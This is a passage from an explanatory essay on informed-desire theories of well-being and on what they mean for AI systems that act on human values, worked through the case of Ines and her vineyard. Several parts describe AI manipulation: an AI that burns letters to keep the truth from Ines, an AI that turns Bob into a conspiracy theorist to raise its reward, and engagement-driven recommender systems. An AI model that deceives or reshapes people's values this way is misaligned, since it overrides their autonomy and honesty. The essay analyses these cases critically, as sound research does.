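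Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls this version A+. A's interests are identified by what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it satisfies one of these interests.

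Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows both facts and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. He would still want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, whatever he might like to drink himself.

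The difference matters because becoming fully informed changes what a person needs. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, but he may well want A to want to learn more. If we copied what A+ wants for himself, we would have to conclude that learning was no good to A. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when we define something by what would happen under a certain condition, but bringing about that condition changes the thing being defined. According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton designed his wording to avoid it.

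Suppose Ines-Plus has read the letters and knows exactly what living and doing research in a port city is like. She might want that life for herself. But Ines has no training, loves the terraces and might be lonely for years, so Ines-Plus might want Ines to keep wanting to stay, and might even want her never to see the letters. Brandt would call Ines's love of the terraces irrational if learning the truth would destroy it, but Railton can allow that she is better off keeping it. Railton also considers a person's ability to acquire new tastes, so if Ines would soon feel at home in the city, Ines-Plus might advise her to go.

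Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed person would give a certain decay a probability of one fifth because the physical facts give it that probability. He suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could eventually make the imaginary A+ unnecessary. An AI with such a theory could advise Ines without simulating her.

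Railton acknowledges that this view requires the order in which a person learns things to make no difference in the end, which he calls a "big 'if'". He also warns that informing people disturbs the desires one is trying to measure, and that even asking them to reflect can do so.

Shemmer raises a different problem: what standard should the informed self use when giving advice? If it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person, we might suspect it of wanting the actual person to suffer. We could require it to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for someone. Shemmer considers requiring instead that the advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He argues that the only coherent version of Railton's view still conflicts with ordinary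 ideas of well-being.

### Smith's convergence claim

Railton doesn't expect everyone to have the same intrinsic interests, because people and their circumstances differ. Michael Smith made a bolder claim about reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that what you have reason to do is what your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances. That self has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates well, which includes revising its desires to make them more coherent. Smith added that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of the kind we have in mind.

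If Smith is right, many of the difficulties in Ines's case disappear. It would not matter which letter she read first. The AI could even consult a fully rational stranger, who would want the same thing as a fully rational Ines for someone with her tastes and in her circumstances.

Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to lead people to agree. But people who argue with each other usually have a good deal in common already, so their agreement is weak evidence about people who start with very different desires. Yudkowsky does not depend on such convergence. He says that CEV would find a chain of moral reasoning that persuades every open-minded human if there were one, but he doubts that there is.

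### Fred's wish not to hate

Yudkowsky uses a story in which Fred decides to kill Steve to argue that an AI should sometimes consider more than what a person would want if they knew the facts. The AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because a less hateful Fred would reject it, and Fred himself wishes not to hate. Fred imagines that losing his hatred would mean becoming a celestial being of pure energy. He eventually realises that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing.

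Facts alone might not turn Fred against the killing. He could imagine Steve's death repeatedly and vividly and still hate him as much as ever, and Brandt would then have to call the hatred rational. Railton's theory can better accommodate Fred's wish, because its test is what Fred-Plus would want Fred to want. Yudkowsky thinks that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would regard Fred's regret about wanting to kill Steve much as we regard his regret about choosing the wrong box.

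We still need to explain why Fred's wish not to hate should outrank his hatred. Sobel notes Smith's argument that Humeans have no reason to favour a desire about one's desires over whichever desire is stronger. We can also imagine a different Fred, brought up to admire feuds, who pities Steve but despises his own pity and wishes he didn't feel it. If an AI weakened this Fred's pity in the extrapolation, as it weakened the first Fred's hatred, it might predict a Fred who kills Steve and is ashamed of having hesitated.

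Yudkowsky says that CEV should capture what is "humane", meaning what humans wish they were. He may be right that most people wish to be kinder. CEV also looks for agreement among many people, most of whom would presumably object to the killing. An AI that extrapolated only the second Fred's wishes would not have that check.

### Whether the informed wish is the person's own

Defenders of these views can say that the AI imposes nothing on Ines, because the informed wish comes from her own tastes, memories and ways of thinking, with knowledge added. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel thinks that a connection to the person's informed responses is enough to avoid this. Someone who would enjoy butter pecan ice cream need not feel alienated from it merely because they have not tried it yet. People also ask locals to recommend restaurants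 without worrying that the resulting desires will be somebody else's.

Yudkowsky also gives people some say in the method. CEV is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out his extrapolated volition. Fred could exclude his hatred. Ines could exclude any desire she would acquire only by losing faith in her family, and the AI could not then use the letters as grounds for selling. If people's extrapolated selves did not want CEV carried out at all, the system would replace itself or shut down.

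The clause leaves it unclear which Ines decides. Yudkowsky refers to the desires you "would want" your volition to take into account, which could mean what Ines would say now or what she would say after some extrapolation. If the present Ines decides, she can protect the attachments she thinks to mention. If the extrapolated Ines decides, she may approve the changes that produced her. Either way, the AI predicts her answer instead of asking her, so it has at most her hypothetical consent.

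Another of Yudkowsky's rules would protect her more directly. He thinks predictions about our distant future selves should count more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. An AI that followed this rule would hesitate to sell the vineyard merely because Ines might want it sold after fifty years of reflection. But it might also block a sale she wanted now if it predicted that she would regret selling. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky decides that CEV's initial design need not include his rules about how strongly it should act.

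### Why ignorance should disqualify a desire

On the usual reading, Brandt and Railton try to explain what is good for people in terms of their desires, without assuming that those things are already good. Enoch asks in *Why idealize?* (2005) why anyone who does this should insist on informed desires. If you use a watch to tell the time, you have a reason to keep its battery charged, because the watch can be wrong. But if the time simply were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, if Ines's desire to stay is what makes staying good for her, it is hard to see how her ignorance could make the desire mistaken.

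Enoch considers some possible answers. Informed desires may agree better with our judgments about what is good for people, but he thinks a theory needs further justification, since many theories could be made to agree with those judgments. People also try to inform themselves before important decisions, but Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, at least implicitly, that some things are valuable whether or not anyone desires them.

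*Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Brandt that raise the same problem. On the first reading, a desire becomes rational by surviving his treatment. On the second, it survives because it was already rational, so something other than the treatment must have made it rational.

Enoch's challenge also applies to the Humean who corrects only beliefs about means. Fred really did want box A, if only as a means, and Enoch says that anyone who gives authority to intrinsic desires but not to instrumental ones must justify that too.

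Sobel replies that the added information is about what the options are like, which doesn't depend on our desires. A person who wants something under a false impression wants it, in a sense, as they imagine it and not as it is. He compares providing this information to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure the taste of toothpaste has gone. They can do this without any view about which flavour the person should prefer. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

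Sobel also rejects the idea that a desire-based theory should start by counting every actual desire, because that would include desires from which people feel alienated, as Fred might from his hatred. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the disagreement continues. Enoch had already conceded that his objection does not defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel counts Brandt and Railton among them.

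Enoch has shown that it is not enough to say that informed desires give better answers. Sobel has given a reason for informing desires that does not assume that some things are good independently of them, but it covers only knowledge of what the options are like. It supports showing Ines the letters and giving her a vivid idea of life in the port city, but not reducing Fred's hatred, because Fred may already know exactly what killing Steve would be like. To justify reducing it, Yudkowsky has to rely on Fred's wish to be a better person.

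The ice cream test also assumes that tasting one flavour does not permanently change how the others taste, so the testers cleanse their palates. Ines cannot unread the letters, and after years of knowing another life vividly, she may no longer be able to tell what staying would have been like for the woman who never left. Rosati, Loeb (1995), Sobel himself (1994) and *On the limits of idealized values* all give reasons to doubt that an informed self could have the authority these theories need.

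## The view that the informed self cannot speak for the person

Suppose Ines-Plus, who has read the letters and knows firsthand what life in the port city is like, advises Ines to sell the vineyard. Ines takes a soil surveyor's advice because he knows more than she does about something she already cares about. Ines-Plus also knows more, but learning it has changed her, so Ines may doubt that they still care about the same things.

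*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) opens with cases where the informed self clearly can speak for the person. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when she learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Both would be grateful for the information, because he already wanted to stay alive and she already wanted to spare the innocent. Critics of full-information accounts think that these easy cases make the theory look better than it is. An adviser who knew as much as the theory requires would be a very strange person, and it is unclear why anyone should listen to her.

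### Whether Ines would care what her adviser wants

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues against full-information accounts. She starts from internalism about a person's good, which is roughly the view that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless that person is capable of caring about it.

1. What is good for Ines must connect with what she can care about. It isn't enough that she would care about it after brain surgery. She must be able to care about it in ordinary good conditions, when she is calm and aware of the available information.
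2. On a full-information account, her good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her. The news that this self wants something for her must therefore have some pull on her, even if the thing itself doesn't move her yet.
3. To understand every life open to Ines, the adviser needs emotional capacities that Ines may lack.
4. Someone with those capacities may care about different things.
5. Ines could therefore hear what her adviser wants for her and remain unmoved, without having made any mistake.
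6. If so, the adviser's wishes don't reliably connect with what Ines cares about, and they can't define what is good for her.

Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, illustrates the third step with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser can't know how this feels to the friends without empathising with them. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

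Rosati does not require the adviser to be the same person as Ines in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allows that we could grant an informed self authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want advice. But she warns that becoming fully informed would change a personality so much that it might introduce traits the original person finds repugnant. After living a thousand family histories from the inside, Ines-Plus might regard all of them, including her own, with mild amusement, but Ines wanted advice from someone who took her family seriously.

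The argument depends heavily on internalism, and Sarch (2010) rejects five arguments Rosati gives for it. If something can be good for people who could never care about it, Ines's indifference to the advice proves nothing. Norlin adds that whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them is an empirical question. Many surely would. A smoker may well be moved by the thought that she would want to stop if she understood what the disease is like.

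Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related complaint from Rosati, who thinks full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu proposes counting the ideals among the motives. The extrapolation would then start from Ines's ideal of loyalty as well as her love of the terraces. This is a sensible amendment, but the extrapolation may not preserve the ideal, since the letters could damage it as easily as they damage the love.

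### One mind, many lives

Rosati also doubts that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. We imagine her taking in all her possible lives from a "birds-eye point of view", each as it would seem to her while she was living it. Norlin illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Choosing between them means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, and only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who adapted enough to appreciate both would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

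Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how one mind could gain the necessary experience. He claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, so the adviser can't simply read reports, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He then considers two ways of acquainting the adviser with all the lives.

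She could live these lives one after another and remember them all. Suppose Ines-Plus spends forty years as a researcher in the port city and then lives the life of the Ines who never left the valley. She would remember the laboratory and compare the harvest with it, which the Ines who never left could not do, so she would experience the life of a returned emigrant. Reversing the order creates a similar problem, because she would arrive in the city already remembering how a whole life in the valley turned out. In either order, her father's death would surprise her only the first time.

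The adviser could instead lose her memory before each new life and recover all her memories at the end. She would then live each life as the person in it does. But she would still have to compare the lives afterwards, from a point of view that all of them had shaped. Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life from that point of view may be very unlike having lived it. A man of fifty may remember that he adored a certain band at fourteen and still find the songs dreadful. His memory is accurate, but he can't settle from memory alone whether to accept his earlier judgment of the songs or his present one. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Ines to speak for her could go through it and stay sane.

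Sobel also objects that an informed person's outlook would go on changing, so Ines has a series of advisers, one for each moment, who may disagree. He further objects that an adviser who had known enormously better lives might conclude that the actual Ines would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The adviser would be judging Ines's life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own, even though it might be a perfectly good life.

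Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ines's devotion to one valley may depend on her having only one life to give it. An adviser who had lived in every valley would understand the devotion, but it is hard to see how she could share it.

Two other critics object to the idea of full information. David Velleman argued against Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in many ways, such as in words or pictures, and that their reactions depend on which way they use. An AI could give Ines a typed summary of the letters, or show her the originals and have the neighbour's great-granddaughter read them aloud. She would learn the same facts either way, but she might sell in one case and stay in the other. Brandt limits the information to the science of the person's own day,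 and Loeb objects that what is good for Ines would then depend implausibly on the date. But without that limit, learning everything relevant would take her many lifetimes.

These arguments seriously weaken the idea that a perfect adviser defines a person's good, but they are less effective against an imperfect adviser. Many people have lived in both a village and a city, and few would call their opinions worthless because they remember the village while living in the city. Norlin points out that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks that Rosati might accept such an account. Murphy likewise suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objections.

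But a modest theory needs a limit on how much information is added. Ines with the letters, Ines with the letters and a year in the city, and Ines with ten years of reflection are all better informed than Ines is now. If they disagree, "better informed" doesn't identify a single one of them.

### A parliament of possible Ineses

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, ask whether Sobel's objections also defeat personal CEV, which is CEV applied to one person. They note that full-information accounts need a plausible answer in every case, because they are meant to explain what it is for something to be good for someone. Personal CEV is a technique for finding out what is good for someone, so it only has to be accurate enough.

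They then describe a version of the technique inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ines, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade votes. No version has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. Disagreement among her successive advisers is also no longer a problem, since a parliament is meant to settle disagreements.

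Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament may still find the actual Ines better off dead, and that no member will have the experience needed to compare her own life with all the others. Choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives led to insanity. The simulated members might also be people themselves, as Yudkowsky had feared.

One advantage of this scheme is that its members can trade. Those who want to leave might agree to stay if the neighbour's descendants got a share of the land, and an AI could learn of that compromise without settling who was right. The voting is more troublesome. Most members extrapolated from before the letters will want to stay, and most of those from afterwards will want to go, so whoever decides how many seats each group gets largely decides the result.

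If the method is a technique for finding out what is good for Ines, and her good isn't simply what her informed selves would want, its defenders must also say what those selves' votes are evidence of. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't. If they did, Enoch's question about why we should prefer informed desires would be easy to answer, because the votes of informed selves would be more reliable evidence.

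Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the essay that the main attraction of such ideas is that a computer could at least approximate them. The AI would build an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, replace the person's beliefs in the model with its own, and run it again. This is close to the strict Humean's policy and has the same difficulty separating Ines's love of the terraces from her belief about who cleared them. Yudkowsky admits that extracting coherent preferences from a messy model of a human isn't trivial.

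### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith was inclined to accept idealizing subjectivism but found three kinds of problem with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. A being with anything like full information would need something closer to a computer the size of a galaxy, and he calls his own version "galaxy Joe". He thinks people instead picture the informed self as themselves after a bit more reading.

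Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. It is full of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them in enormously complex patterns, computing something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, and that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He can't tell whether that means galaxy Joe is right or only that galaxy Joe is an alien who started out as Carlsmith.

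If programmers had written "maximize paperclips" into a particular place in a robot's code, we could make the robot cleverer and then check whether the instruction was still there. Humans have no such place where their values are written, so idealizing subjectivists let the idealization determine what a person's values are. They therefore can't choose an idealization by asking whether it preserves those values. Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose one.

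Giving a person all the facts is the obvious candidate for a procedure that has authority whatever she thinks of it, but the result may depend on the order in which she learns them. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. Perhaps we could discount any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who can persuade people of anything. Carlsmith notes that this would make many ordinary attachments suspect, because a child brought up somewhere else would have loved a different home town. Ines's love of her valley would fail this test even before she was shown the letters.

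We might instead use whichever procedure the person trusts now. Then we have to decide what to do when people are torn between procedures, and explain why their opinions about procedures should outrank everything else they care about. They might also trust the wrong procedure. Some people would choose to stop learning early and keep their illusions, or agree to look at whirling pixels that hack their brains.

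Finally, using the procedure that people would choose if they were idealized is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one the best voting system would elect. Requiring a procedure to win the approval of the self it produces doesn't help much either, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that idealization is useless. The various procedures might lead to roughly the same place, and even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. For example, he doubts that many of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. This seems right, and it would let an AI use extrapolation more safely. If nearly every informed Ines would be horrified to see the terraces bulldozed, the AI has a good reason not to bulldoze them, even though the same selves disagree about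 whether she should sell.

The problem of passivity remains even if all the procedures agree. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. The theory's answer is then to do whatever you would do in exactly this situation, which is no help because you are already in it. At some point you have to make a choice that doesn't copy anyone else's, and Carlsmith thinks that people partly create their values by making such choices. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith writes that "your counterfactual self does not bind you," and replies that the friend could reject that self and everything in him that led to it.

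On this view Ines-Plus is one adviser among many, and Ines decides how much to listen to her. An AI could predict the decision, but predicting it would not be the same as Ines deciding. One objection is that a choice answerable to no standard would be arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but he points out that people aren't indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. If creating a value is also a choice that can't go wrong, Ines could never regret creating one as a mistake, only as something she no longer wants. Many people who have given up a home would say their regret is more than no longer wanting what they chose.

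### Choices that nobody can evaluate beforehand

Carlsmith's adviser is imaginary, but L. A. Paul finds a similar difficulty in ordinary decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, all your friends have already changed and are thrilled, and they tell you that you can't possibly understand while you are human.

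Paul argues that people can't assign a utility to a transformative experience beforehand if its value depends on what the new life is like from the inside, because they don't yet know what it is like. Afterwards they know, but they may be judging it by values that the experience gave them. In Paul's example of choosing whether to become a vampire, the vampires' enthusiasm has the same problem, because they already like being vampires.

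One reply is that not knowing how much you would like something is another kind of uncertainty. Ines could ask people like herself who left their villages. If 70 per cent of them rate their new lives at 9 and 30 per cent at 1, she can give leaving an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 and compare that with her 10 for staying. Paul objects that someone who settles such a question by looking up how other people felt isn't deciding from her own point of view, and so isn't choosing authentically. The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul differently, arguing that people in this position lack the knowledge they would need to rely on such probabilities.

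Paul's objection seems too strong as a general rule, since people sensibly consult statistics before having surgery. It has more force for Ines. She can learn from the figures how people felt once they had changed, but she wants to know whether to become one of them. Paul suggests that people can sometimes approach such a choice by asking whether they want to discover what they would become.

An AI with better data could replace the 70 per cent with a forecast specific to Ines, but she still wouldn't know what the life was like. It could try to acquaint her vividly with the port city before she decides. If it succeeded, though, that acquaintance would itself be the transformative experience, and she would have had it before making the choice it was meant to inform.

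### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might push him to remain child-free, while his future values as a parent might favour having adopted. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that someone in this position should think of himself as a collective made up of selves with different values. A collective can reach a decision by combining its members' opinions. Pettigrew combines them by taking a weighted average:

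utility for the whole person = a × U(past) + b × U(present) + c × U(future), where a + b + c = 1

We can apply this to Ines's ratings. Before the letters, she rated staying 10 and leaving 2. After them, she rated staying 3 and leaving 9. If her past selves agreed with her present self, we can combine the ratings, giving the later Ines a weight of c and the earlier Ines a weight of 1 − c. Staying then scores 10 − 7c and leaving scores 2 + 7c.

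| Weight of the later Ines | Staying | Leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | Stay |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Stay |
| 4/7 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 3/4 | 4.75 | 7.25 | Leave |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | Leave |

Leaving wins only if the later Ines gets more than four sevenths of the weight. One rule weights her selves by the number of adult years in which she holds each set of values. If she reads the letters at 38, with twenty adult years behind her and forty ahead, the later Ines gets two thirds of the weight, and leaving wins by 6.7 to 5.3. If she reads them at 58, with forty years behind her and twenty ahead, staying wins by 7.7 to 4.3. Giving her past, present and future selves a third each also favours staying, as does giving less weight to future selves who have little in common with her now. None of these rules is absurd, and each would seem fairer to one Ines than to another.

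Another problem with averaging is that utilities have no natural unit. If we double all the later Ines's ratings, to 6 for staying and 18 for leaving, staying averages 8 and leaving averages 10 with equal weights, which reverses the result. We could try to calibrate the two scales with something both women care about equally, such as avoiding toothache, provided that the letters haven't changed how much Ines minds toothache.

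Pettigrew's proposal is still an improvement on asking Ines afterwards whether she is glad. In later work, Pettigrew discusses nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. He takes up a worry raised in 2019 by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Averaging counts the earlier values even when nobody holds them any more.

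Averaging the ratings of her present and future selves can also give an AI a reason to keep the truth from Ines. If she never sees the letters, she stays, and both selves rate that at 10, so the average is 10 whatever the weights. If she sees them and leaves, the average can't exceed 9. By this calculation, the AI should apparently burn the letters. Doubling the later Ines's ratings would change that result too, provided she had more than half the weight. The calculation also leaves out any value Ines puts on knowing the truth about her family and on deciding for herself whether to read the letters.

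## The view that a value change needs the person's own agreement at each step

On one view, a change in someone's values has authority if the person agreed to it while it was happening and could have stopped it. An AI that burned the letters would be deciding how Ines's values develop without asking her, and so would an AI that read them aloud to her because it predicted that she would be glad afterwards. The view holds that both AIs would be wrong for this reason, whichever version of Ines would have the better values.

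The view avoids several earlier difficulties, since nobody has to imagine an adviser who has lived every possible life or compare ratings that have no common unit. It also fits how people treat their friends. If a friend takes you to concerts until you love jazz, they have changed what you care about, but you went willingly and could have stayed at home. An AI that only predicted Ines's agreement, and sold the vineyard on that basis, would not have met the requirement for her actual agreement at each step.

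### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) begins a series of posts on value change by arguing that people's values are malleable. She goes on to argue that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes people undergo. "Legitimate" here describes how a change came about, much as an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Ammann wants to assess changes this way because a change of values also changes the standards by which the person would judge the result.

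Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that chooses what to show people online, supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed.

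All three end up with the same value, so the end state can't explain why Daniel's case seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann suggests that what matters is how far the person directed the process and remained able to slow it, stop it or change its course. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. Finley's case is somewhere in between, since nobody coerced Finley, but the videos served a company's commercial interests and may have been hard to stop watching.

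Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something also matters. Ammann borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard the idea of a proleptic reason, one based on a value that the person only partly grasps so far. Paul argues that people can't evaluate a transformative experience beforehand, but Callard thinks they can rationally acquire a new value by working towards it once they have begun to glimpse it.

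If Ines had always wondered what research was like and asked to see more of it, she would resemble Daniel. If an AI filled her evenings with films of the port city because its owner sold flats there, she would be more like Finley. The requirement that people can stop partway is harder to apply to the letters, because she could read them in ten minutes, and by the time she knew what they said, it would be too late to stop. The requirement suits slow changes much better than sudden discoveries.

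One could reply that people sometimes accept a change knowing they can't stop halfway, as when they cross a bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann sees the appeal of this, particularly where being able to commit themselves makes people better off. But she is wary of justifying such a change by saying that the person's extrapolated self would approve, because there may be several such selves and we don't know what they would accept.

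She also admits that her standard would rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow gave everyone a legitimate part in the process. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop paper with the same argument, adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate value change either. An AI that burned the letters to protect Ines's attachment could be preventing such a change.

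Childhood is a harder case, and Ammann intends to test her account against parenting and education. Ines never agreed to love the valley. Her parents raised her there, and she loved it before she could judge whether to. If every value needed the person's agreement, her present values would fail the requirement along with any new ones. A defender therefore has to say that the requirement begins once a person can agree, and that it protects the values people already have, however they got them.

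### Preferences about how preferences change

People don't all want the same protection. Ines might welcome a blunt cousin who tells her the truth about the family, but resent an AI that brings it up gently over several months. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. Someone with racist instincts may have a meta-preference to be rid of them, and also a preference-change preference against having them removed with subliminal messages.

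Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's character are fine. The draft EU AI Act they discuss would have prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause harm.

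The paper also raises a problem for full-information accounts, because wanting to be guided by one's calm, well-informed self is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional times. Ines may trust what she feels at the end of a harvest more than what she thinks in a quiet room, and an AI that extrapolated from her calm thoughts would overrule her without telling her.

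But they don't think a weak meta-preference should automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is sensible, though it leaves open how strong Fred's wish not to hate would have to be before an AI could act on it against his hatred.

People can care about something for its own sake without caring whether they always will. Parents who love playing with a small child don't usually want to be playing the same games in twenty years. Somebody might object that if Ines would willingly let a value change, perhaps it was only instrumental, and her real final values are her views about how the rest should change. This objection defines a final value as one the person would refuse to change.

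An AI does need to distinguish a new preference from a new value. If people construct preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, a new preference need not reflect a new value. Ines may prefer to leave after a forecast that the vines will fail, and still value everything she valued before. She would then have no value change to agree to, though she may still want a say in what happens to the vines.

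Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences can't serve as the target for a general-purpose AI because they change and depend on context. They would instead have the AI meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. A good family solicitor who found the letters would probably tell Ines that they existed, warn her that they were upsetting and ask whether she wanted them. The solicitor could do this without knowing whether the earlier or the later Ines was right about the vineyard. Such standards seem a better guide to conduct than any of the theories about her true values, although standards that many people negotiate may not match one person's preferences about how she herself changes.

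People's preferences about how their preferences change can also change. If an AI first made Ines more relaxed about persuasion, she might approve methods that she would have refused a month earlier. She therefore has to agree to a method before anyone uses it on her, and even that may not help if an earlier method, which she did approve, made her more willing to agree.

### An AI that can change the preferences it serves

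An AI's designers face Pettigrew's question of which values to go by when values will change, but in their case the AI may cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI acts step by step. It contains the possible states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how likely each state is to follow, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes. In the new model, it can:

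- s is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- a is the AI's action.
- T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after that action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to the step from s to s′.

Two versions of a person can rate the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that could come to exist.

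In their main example, an AI has two options at each step. It can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state but at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose he scores the AI doing nothing at 0 in either state, and the AI acts five times.

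If the AI uses Bob's values at each moment, showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. If it uses the values he ends up with, the score is 500, because the final Bob approves of all five steps. If it uses the values he started with, the score is −500 and the AI should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
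|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Converts him | Ignores what earlier Bobs wanted |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts out | Leaves him alone | Can lock in his first values |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course |
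| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that somebody has picked | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick it |
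| ParetoUD | Every Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, an AI aims to please people as they are at each moment, but it can raise the total by turning them into people with higher scores. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the person's long-run average score is higher after it than it could be without it. They think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have an objective close to real-time reward.

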